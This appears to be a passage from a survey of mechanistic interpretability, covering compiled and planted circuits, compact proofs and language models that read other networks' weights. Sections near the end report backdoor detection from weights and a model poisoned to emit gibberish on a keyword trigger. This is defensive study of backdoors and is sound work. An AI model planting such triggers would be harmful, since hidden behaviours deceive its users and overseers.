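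Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the weights that are zero. Among the weights that have an effect, about 85 per cent in OpenAI's model and 90 per cent in the sparse story model have no reliable description. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Where the method works, it reveals details that activations don't show. One neuron in OpenAI's model seems to detect numbers, but its nine input weights have different descriptions, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" also has weights that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed".

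The results also support part of the string-closing circuit on ordinary code. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99, and the one from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. Another weight in the circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best description of this weight scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the functions could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

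## Known circuits and proofs as checks on an explanation

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained network in advance, so the experiments described so far had no known answer to check against. Researchers can get around this by building a transformer around a chosen circuit and testing whether a search method finds it. They can also use an explanation to prove something about the network, then judge the explanation by how strong the proof is and how little computation it takes.

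### Writing a transformer as a program

RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its programs work on sequences with one value per token position, and its operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations, such as adding 1 to every value, correspond to MLP layers. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, which gives an attention pattern. `aggregate` then averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.

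This program reverses its input:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `indices` is 0, 1, 2 and `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0. Each position attends to the position whose index equals its own target:

| Position | Target | Attention to "h" | Attention to "e" | Attention to "y" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | y |
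| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | e |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | h |

A transformer needs two attention layers for this, because it first has to compute the input's length. In the first layer, every position attends equally to the whole input and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. For "hey" the average is 1/3, which an MLP layer turns into 3. The second attention layer produces the pattern in the table. GPT-2 couldn't produce it, because its heads can't attend to later positions. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP for encoders, which are transformers without that restriction.

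*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. It works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block, arranges the blocks in layers, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. A variable like the target position gets one dimension per possible value, so the QK matrix for `flip` needs large entries only where the target equals the index. If the matching position scores 10 and the other two score 0, the match receives 99.99 per cent of the attention.

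Another program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has 14 residual dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP layer computes whether each token is "x", and an attention head averages the results so far to get the answer.

Every weight in a compiled model has a known purpose, but the weights are very different from trained ones. Most weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition. A search method could do well on compiled models because of these peculiarities and then fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

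They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. It seemed to store each target position as a single number instead of using one dimension per possible position. Because compression had changed the circuit, the program was no longer a reliable reference for checking explanations of the model.

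### Training a network around a planted circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained new weights to carry out the compiled circuits. They assigned each part of a circuit to a head or MLP layer in a fresh transformer, and trained the transformer to respond to activation patching as the compiled model does.

Suppose the input to the "x" model is "xacx", and we replace the MLP layer's record of which tokens are "x" with the record from "aaxa". The attention head should now average 0, 0, 1, 0, so the output should be 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4. A network that computed the fraction in another way would give different numbers. Training penalises any difference from the expected output, as well as wrong answers on unpatched inputs. It also penalises the network if patching a part outside the planted circuit changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues left out this last penalty,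 parts outside the circuit did affect the answers.

The collection has 86 transformers, 85 with compiled circuits and one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In the only task with a numerical comparison of weights, the KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network's weights was 0.16 for the collection's network and 6.87 for the compiled one. ACDC, the search algorithm that removes edges one at a time, also behaved more like it did on ordinary networks when run on the collection's networks than when run on compiled ones.

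Gupta and colleagues then ran five search methods on 16 of the models and scored how well each separated the planted edges from the rest. ACDC did about as well as EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points. ACDC clearly beat plain attribution patching, with a randomly drawn ACDC score being the higher of the two about 91 per cent of the time. It also beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the nodes, 74 per cent of the time by the same measure. In earlier tests on circuits found by hand, Conmy and colleagues could not tell whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better, and plain attribution patching mostly did better than ACDC.

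Plain attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They trained each model until it passed every patching test, and found afterwards that its gradients were very small. This is bad for plain attribution patching, which relies on gradients at a single point.

The planted circuits aren't a perfect ground truth either. Patching or mean-ablating any single part outside the circuit has almost no effect, as intended, but setting one to zero sometimes has an effect. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit of the "x" model at once, none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, though 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. The models are also tiny and each performs only one task, so they only test whether a method can find a circuit when there aren't thousands of others around it.

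*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of these circuits to test language-model agents.

### Many explanations for one network

A planted circuit can show that a method found the right answer, but not that the usual tests would have rejected wrong ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks small enough to let them try an enormous number of explanations. The networks are MLPs with no attention, and the main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

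They first ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them got every answer right. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

Many labels are possible because a neuron's values can often be divided into "true" and "false" in more than one place. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The choice affects which labels are possible for the neurons after it.

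Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, one computes "a or b, but not both", and another computes "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

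The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

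These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as separate explanations. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test perfectly is harder to dismiss. Similarly, much of the evidence about the networks that combine permutations fitted two competing accounts.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

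- Uniqueness may not matter. An explanation that predicts what the network will do, or lets someone control it, is useful even if others do so equally well.
- Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit. In these experiments that didn't leave a single winner, and it seems arbitrary to reject a different algorithm because it needs one more neuron.
- The tests could be stricter, requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out.
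- Researchers could demand that an explanation pass several different kinds of test.
- There may be no unique answer to find. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points.

The first response is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, but much less so for someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs, since two algorithms that agree on every tested input can differ on others. The third response seems the most promising for small networks, because none of the tests here checked an explanation against the weights. Méloux and colleagues concede that large transformers may not have the same problem, but say that anyone who believes this should show why.

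### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test, which is to use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The proof has to cover every input and every weight, so anything the explanation gets wrong or leaves out makes the bound weaker or the proof longer.

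"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head, no MLP layer and a 32-dimensional residual stream. Their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

The attention head's tables, read as in the one-layer language models, give a simple explanation in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score hardly depends on the current token and rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the attended number, so 21 receives $e^{1.24}\approx 3.4$ times as much attention as 20. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 21, the single 21 gets about 53 per cent of the attention and the three 20s share the rest. In the OV table, a number's own logit is about 22 higher than the average of the others. The head therefore puts the logit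 for 21 only about 1.5 above the logit for 20, and the direct path's small contribution could reverse that order.

The simplest proof uses none of this and consists of running the network on all $64^4$ (nearly 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input would multiply the work by 64.

A proof that needs less computation uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Take the input 7, 15, 21, 20. The largest number is 21, and the network makes its prediction at the last position, which holds 20. The other two numbers, 7 and 15, can't pull the answer further from 21 than two copies of whichever is worse. So if the network is right with two 7s and with two 15s, it is also right with one of each. (The order of the numbers has a small effect, for which the proof assumes the worst case.) The proof therefore only has to check inputs with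 at most three different numbers, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the length of the input.

Proofs that need even less computation do not check every combination of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the attended number. If two numbers are both far below the maximum, the head gives them so little attention that the proof can treat them alike and use the worse of their two effects for both. The table shows the average results over the 151 networks.

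| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the attention table and the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |

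The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third saves only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. (The simplified versions would save more with a larger vocabulary.)

The averaging trick helps when a proof has to find the worst case of two quantities separately. Suppose the first quantity is 0 in situation A and 10 in situation B, while the second is about 10 in A and about 0 in B. Their total is always about 10, but adding their minimums gives about 0, because one minimum comes from A and the other from B. The trick takes the second quantity's average in each situation, subtracts it from the second quantity and adds it to the first. The first is then about 10 in both situations, and only small variations are left to minimise separately. Using the trick requires knowing which quantities vary with what,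 and in these networks that knowledge doubled the guarantee.

Better explanations also gave better guarantees for the same amount of computation. The attention table is close to rank one in all 151 networks, and the proofs that treat it as rank one guaranteed a higher accuracy in the networks where it was closer. The method also exposed a gap in the explanation of the OV table. Gross and colleagues could see that the table copies, but found no way to verify this with less computation than multiplying the matrices out. The table has 64 rows and a rank of at most 32, so it can't be an exact copying table, and nobody has explained how the trained one comes close enough.

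*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity, whichever method produced it. The guarantees that Wu and colleagues calculated for networks trained on permutations are an example.

### Why small errors add up

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices. Approximating the table as rank one introduces little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately, without multiplying them out, would take less computation, but when Gross and colleagues did this, the bound on the error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

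A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Multiplying four matrices means summing over 32 dimensions three times. If every entry is 1 or −1 at random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and a typical entry of the product is about $\sqrt{32}^{\,3}\approx 181$ in size. If nothing is known about the signs, a proven bound has to cover the case where all the terms have the same sign, which gives $32^3 = 32{,}768$.

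The leftover parts of a trained network behave much like the random case. They are small and mostly cancel, but there may be no short reason why, and a proof can't rely on the cancellation without establishing it. Adversarial masks cause a similar problem in parameter decomposition. The problem gets worse with more layers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing guaranteed bounds with estimates of what typically happens.

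### The MLP layer as numerical integration

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to a transformer that has one. This transformer adds modulo 59 with its attention fixed, as in the Pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had checked that its MLP layer doubles the angle of the averaged point by trying all the inputs, which is equivalent to the brute-force proof.

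The neurons follow the same pattern as those in He and colleagues' network, with one main frequency each, an output phase of about twice the input phase $\varphi$, and phases spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up the neurons at one frequency is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies a rectangle, with its phase giving the position and the size of its weights giving the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be

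$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the logit that the algorithm needs, apart from the factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$ that all the neurons share.

The formula leads to an error bound that is quick to compute. Only the $|x|$ half of ReLU contributes to the integral. The slope of the resulting curve never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these limits takes one pass over the neurons and covers every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

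| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The actual errors show that the integral describes well what the neurons compute. The limits on those errors are below 100 per cent, which Yip and colleagues count as success, but they are at least ten times the actual errors. The cause is again cancellation. Where the rectangles are too crowded on one part of the curve and too sparse on the next, the two errors partly offset each other, and nobody has found a way to account for this that takes little computation.

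The explanation fits well for many, but not all, of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the doubling of the phase also held closely at every important frequency.

It also led them to a puzzle. The Pizza formula explained 86 per cent of the variance in the main network's logits, while the Clock formula, which should have been wrong for this network, explained 98 per cent. The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second wave, at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to

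$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

When the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, $w_k(a-b)$ is half a turn, so the Pizza term vanishes and this one is largest. It covers the cases where the Pizza fails, so the total looks like a Clock. This also explains how the weaker circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network can help.

### Networks that nobody has explained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, released *AlgZoo* as a challenge to the field. *AlgZoo* contains transformers and recurrent networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC felt it more or less fully understood has 32 weights. ARC's researchers had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but had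 not succeeded.

These numbers seem odd next to the addition network's roughly 226,000 weights. The difference is mostly in the standard of explanation. Nanda and colleagues explained that network's algorithm, but not exactly how accurate the network is or where its errors come from. *AlgZoo* acknowledges the earlier work on brackets, modular addition and groups, but argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

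In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposed measuring full understanding of a network by how well researchers can estimate its loss from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling would be with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because, with 10,000 random inputs, an estimate of an accuracy near 90 per cent is typically off by only 0.3 percentage points. But unlike a compact proof, the estimate from the weights doesn't have to be a guaranteed bound, so researchers can treat leftover errors as noise that mostly cancels. Hilton says that even this target can be surprisingly difficult to reach for networks with a few hundred weights.

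## Language models that read the weights of other networks

Explaining even a small network by hand takes a long time, so automating some of the work would let researchers examine far more networks.

*Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud et al., 2024) fully automates the translation of some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, into Python programs. The software tries to express a trained network's internal state as a few bits or integers, then searches for formulas that update them. It recovered working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks without using a language model. GPT-4 could write programs for 30 of the 62, but failed on 13 of the tasks that the software solved. The method works only when the network's state can be reduced to a few discrete values.

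A more general approach is to train one model to turn another's weights directly into an interpretation. Much of the earlier work of this kind predicted simpler things, such as a network's training settings or accuracy, according to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024).

### A model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. A learned projection turns each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the language model processes like a word, and a tag identifies the matrix the row came from. The language model saw a different transformer at every training step, so it had to learn to calculate with weights instead of memorising them.

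The language model abruptly learned to compute dot products, another case of grokking. But when it had to compute a whole MLP layer in one pass, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent because it had learned to ignore the MLP weights. A classifier that uses only the vector entering the layer is right 45.1 per cent of the time, because of the residual stream. Kabra and colleagues then split the transformer's computation into five passes of the language model, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix, and used ordinary code for the non-linear steps. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99 per cent, so the model could read the weights but couldn't chain several calculations in one pass. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) examines the same distinction in clinical prediction networks by giving frontier models a calculator.

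Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The networks it was trained on had harmless defects but no backdoors. The model gave a network with a standard backdoor a higher suspicion score than a clean network 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a threshold that caught 94 per cent of the backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks.

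The model seems to have detected backdoors without identifying what the networks compute. Starting from the version that could simulate transformers lowered overall detection from 81 to 73 per cent on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. Kabra and colleagues say that the model picks up statistical signs of a backdoor and not its mechanism.

### What GPT-6 Astra could tell from weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that a general-purpose model could read weights without special training. The MIT researchers used the term "weight-space programming" for reading, editing and writing weights in this way. In their best-known trial, they trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They then pasted each network's 17,253 weights into a prompt and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network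 played. Without tools, Astra identified all four games.

Other trials gave Astra more help. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) called the report misleading because it presents quite different techniques as one ability. The table covers the trials that involved reading weights.

| Question | Network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
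| Which game does it play? | 17,253 weights | weights as text, no tools | right for 4 of 4 networks |
| Which shape does it draw? | 23,824 weights | weights as text, no tools | right for 3 of 3 networks |
| What language was it trained on, and which heads copy? | transformer, 7.2 million weights | Python, without running the network | both right for 3 of 3 networks |
| Which of two models is sycophantic? | transformers, 270 million weights | Python, without running the networks | wrong in 4 of 4 attempts |
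| The same | the same | Python and attention patterns on up to 16 texts | right for 3 of 3 pairs |

(A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user whether or not the user is right.) Astra therefore did not read any transformer without tools in these trials.

### How much the input layer gives away

Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the game networks are unusually easy to read. Each input stands for one square of a 10 × 10 grid and one of five channels, and the prompt labels the channels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each input has 32 weights, so the first layer contains 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights. Goedecke measured the size of the weights from each square with three lines of Python and plotted the results as a heatmap. In the heatmap for the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent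 channel form a line along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues explain why this picture forms in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). If an object never occupies a square, the input for that pair is always zero, so its weights receive no gradient and stay close to their small starting values. The first layer is therefore roughly a map of where each kind of object appeared during training.

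Astra may be able to picture such a map without plotting it. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) saved an image as a plain list of numbers and gave Astra the list without saying that it was an image or how wide the image was. Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades.

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the game test three times per network. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were right every time, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they had not been guessing from the prompt alone.

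They then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layout of each game but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to whack the mole by choosing the action "do nothing". In another game, a spaceship shoots at an asteroid falling towards it. Astra misidentified this game as Frogger three times and never detected that the ship was firing.

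A third game, in which the player stays on one row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot, was a partial exception. In one of three runs, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because they have strong weights even though the player never leaves the row.

Reading the weights is harder without labelled channels, but still possible. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained networks on four Atari games, with the console's 128 bytes of memory as inputs. Opus 5.5 identified three of the four games and was right in 14 of 20 attempts. However, researchers have published lists of which byte stores which object's position in each game, and Kundu found that these lists mattered.

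Single runs can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got this small open model to identify three of the MIT games, with one attempt at each. Goworek and colleagues found that it was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

### Correct structure, remembered names

A language model can find real structure in a network's weights and then interpret it from memory. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools and no class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a common dataset of images in ten classes, where outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 usually stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Opus 5.5 found that several hidden units have output weights of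 one sign for the vehicle outputs and the opposite sign for the animal outputs, and it named the dataset correctly.

Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, changing only the order of the outputs. Opus 5.5 found the split in its new position but still named classes by their usual order, in which output 2 is "bird". Output 2 was now "airplane", and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It also answered CIFAR-10 for networks trained on photographs of fast food and for one whose weights Ahmed had shuffled. Most of these results come from single runs, but the reordering is a good test because it leaves the mechanism intact while making the remembered answer wrong.

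Kundu found a similar split in transformers. As in the MIT trial, these were small models trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English, and Opus 5.5 was given only their middle blocks. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that copies most, as measured by running the small model, and gave English as the language of the training text. Without the embedding and unembedding, nothing directly connects the weights to particular characters, so it is understandable that Opus 5.5 guessed the language.

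Astra named the right language in every attempt, but Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62. The copying heads are stronger evidence. Astra found all of them in each model, with no false positives, by multiplying weight matrices as Elhage and colleagues had done. Goworek and colleagues quote the MIT team's remark that the prompt never mentioned this method. Astra had presumably learned the method from published research, but still had to apply it correctly to new weights.

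### Diagnosing language models

The evidence on sycophancy is mixed. Maier points out that Astra's three correct answers after seeing attention patterns would happen by chance one time in eight. Kundu reports that Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic model in six of six attempts from weights alone, though it also had the vocabulary and embedding. It made two attempts on each of three pairs, which is weaker evidence than six separate pairs would be.

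Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could find a poisoned language model by reading its weights as text, without running any code. They trained two 190-million-parameter models and poisoned one to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten runs. When they instead added the poison through extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten runs, which is not clearly better than chance.

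Astra did not find the keyword in either case. Its evidence in the first case was that a few special tokens, which rarely occur in normal text, had trained embeddings in one model and apparently untrained ones in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the embeddings had changed because the gibberish used tokens from the whole vocabulary, which would make the change a real trace of the poisoning but not a sign of the trigger.

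Repairing a model doesn't prove the diagnosis was right either. The MIT team asked Astra to make the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, and let it run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. The model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a single direction that MLP layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction from 0.016 per cent of the weights. The model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

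When Kundu repeated the experiment, Opus 5.5 raised the score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent without changing that direction. It rescaled the final normalisation and adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Rescaling the normalisation alone, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, raised the score to about 21 per cent. Different edits can stop the repetition, so the improvement doesn't show that Astra found the cause of the repetition.

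### Two benchmarks

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) introduces WEBench, a set of 210 tasks with small networks, to test the limits of these abilities. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train or fit anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83 per cent. The table shows how many it passed in the three operations closest to interpretation, grouped by what determines the right answer.

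| Operation | Weights alone | Weights and stated statistical assumptions | Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a property of a network | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 65 of 126 |
| Diagnose a fault | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | – |
| Verify a claim | 15 of 15 | – | 32 of 57 |
| All ten operations | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 |

One task in the first column is to find the highest output that a six-layer ReLU network can produce over a range of inputs. This is a hard mathematical problem, but it has an exact answer that doesn't depend on what the inputs mean. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that a network had learned from data, and 228 also depended on how the network behaves on unseen data.

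Missing data doesn't fully explain these failures, because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a failure only if they could show that a solution within the rules works. In five of the task families with failures, programs of 2 to 30 lines pass most instances. In the failures they analysed, Astra relied on false assumptions it hadn't checked, such as that a non-linear network was linear. The overall pass rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because the researchers varied the difficulty to find where Astra's performance declined. A newer version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a small sample of the hardest tasks.

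*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes more work on transformers. Ten of its 42 tasks test whether a language model can read a network's weights without running the network. In one, the model has to locate induction heads in a transformer whose embedding and unembedding are missing. This is possible in principle because the composition scores of Elhage and colleagues use only the attention matrices. In another task, the model is given the change in weights from a round of fine-tuning and has to identify the concept that the fine-tuning taught.

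To prevent models from recalling where a known head is, Marasini and colleagues rotate or reorder the dimensions of each network without changing its output. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the reading tasks, and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. The averages cover both transformers and simple game-playing networks, and each model ran each task only once or twice. In a separate set of tasks, models must judge whether another language model has a skill that a fault is blocking or never learned it. The three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these, roughly what guessing would give.

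### Recovering a mechanism

The clearest case of a language model recovering a complete mechanism involves a network that plays Breakout, whose weights the language model Astra had written from scratch. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 separately to translate the weights into Python. Both models had the game's source code and could analyse the weights, but they were not allowed to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both found that two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

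The two models also reproduced the mistakes of weaker networks exactly, which they could not have done just by recognising Breakout. But these networks are much simpler than trained ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and its units act as on-off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, and most of them are small.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on transformers. Opus 5.5 wrote the weights of small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks and described each in at most 200 words. A new session then rebuilt the transformers from these descriptions, and all of them answered every test question correctly. The new session also knew the task, so correct answers alone don't show that the description captured the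 mechanism. The sizes are more informative, because the rebuilt transformers had on average 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

Khan and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, to test explanations of trained networks whose mechanisms are known. It uses 84 of the planted circuits in InterpBench, which contain 163 attention heads and MLP layers in total. Search methods such as ACDC and MechRL find which parts belong to a circuit. In AgenticInterpBench, an agent is given these parts and must explain what each one does. The agent can write code and run the network.

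The agent examines one part at a time, proposes what that part does and designs an experiment to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times. For example, in the network that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", an agent saw that the first MLP layer's output was larger or smaller depending on whether the token was "x". It proposed that the layer detects "x", then swapped activations between "x" tokens and other tokens and checked that the network's answers changed accordingly.

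| Language model | Right category for each part | Quality of each description | Right task for the whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

There are only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would score 0.44, so the descriptions measure understanding better. The three stronger models usually based their proposals on what they had observed, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Sonnet's code ran 93% of the time, but its experiments often tested only part of the proposal. All four models are older than Astra and Opus 5.5.

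Khan and colleagues also ran Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without these prescribed steps. On 31 circuits, it identified the overall task as often as before, 77 per cent of the time, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs. An agent can therefore describe a network's task correctly without learning anything about its mechanism.

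The benchmark leaves out the indirect-object circuit because a model could repeat the published explanation. Khan and colleagues tried the method on an ordinary language model, using a recently published circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Sonnet described eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly and the other two partly. Gemini got seven wrong, often because it assumed that a part whose activations pointed to the answer must have helped produce it.

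## What small-model circuits explain in larger language models

Addition is a good test of whether small-model circuits help explain larger models, because researchers know in detail how a one-layer network adds modulo 113, and every capable language model can add. But a language model has to compute sums like 36 + 59 = 95 without wrapping around at any modulus, using weights it also uses to write code and poems.

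### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the small network's waves in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. They applied a Fourier transform to GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer, across the numbers from 0 to 360, and found clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with a period of 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it encodes the last digit, and one with a period of 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

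For numbers below 100, the residual stream also has a direction along which the numbers lie roughly in order of size. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the vector for the number $a$ as

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

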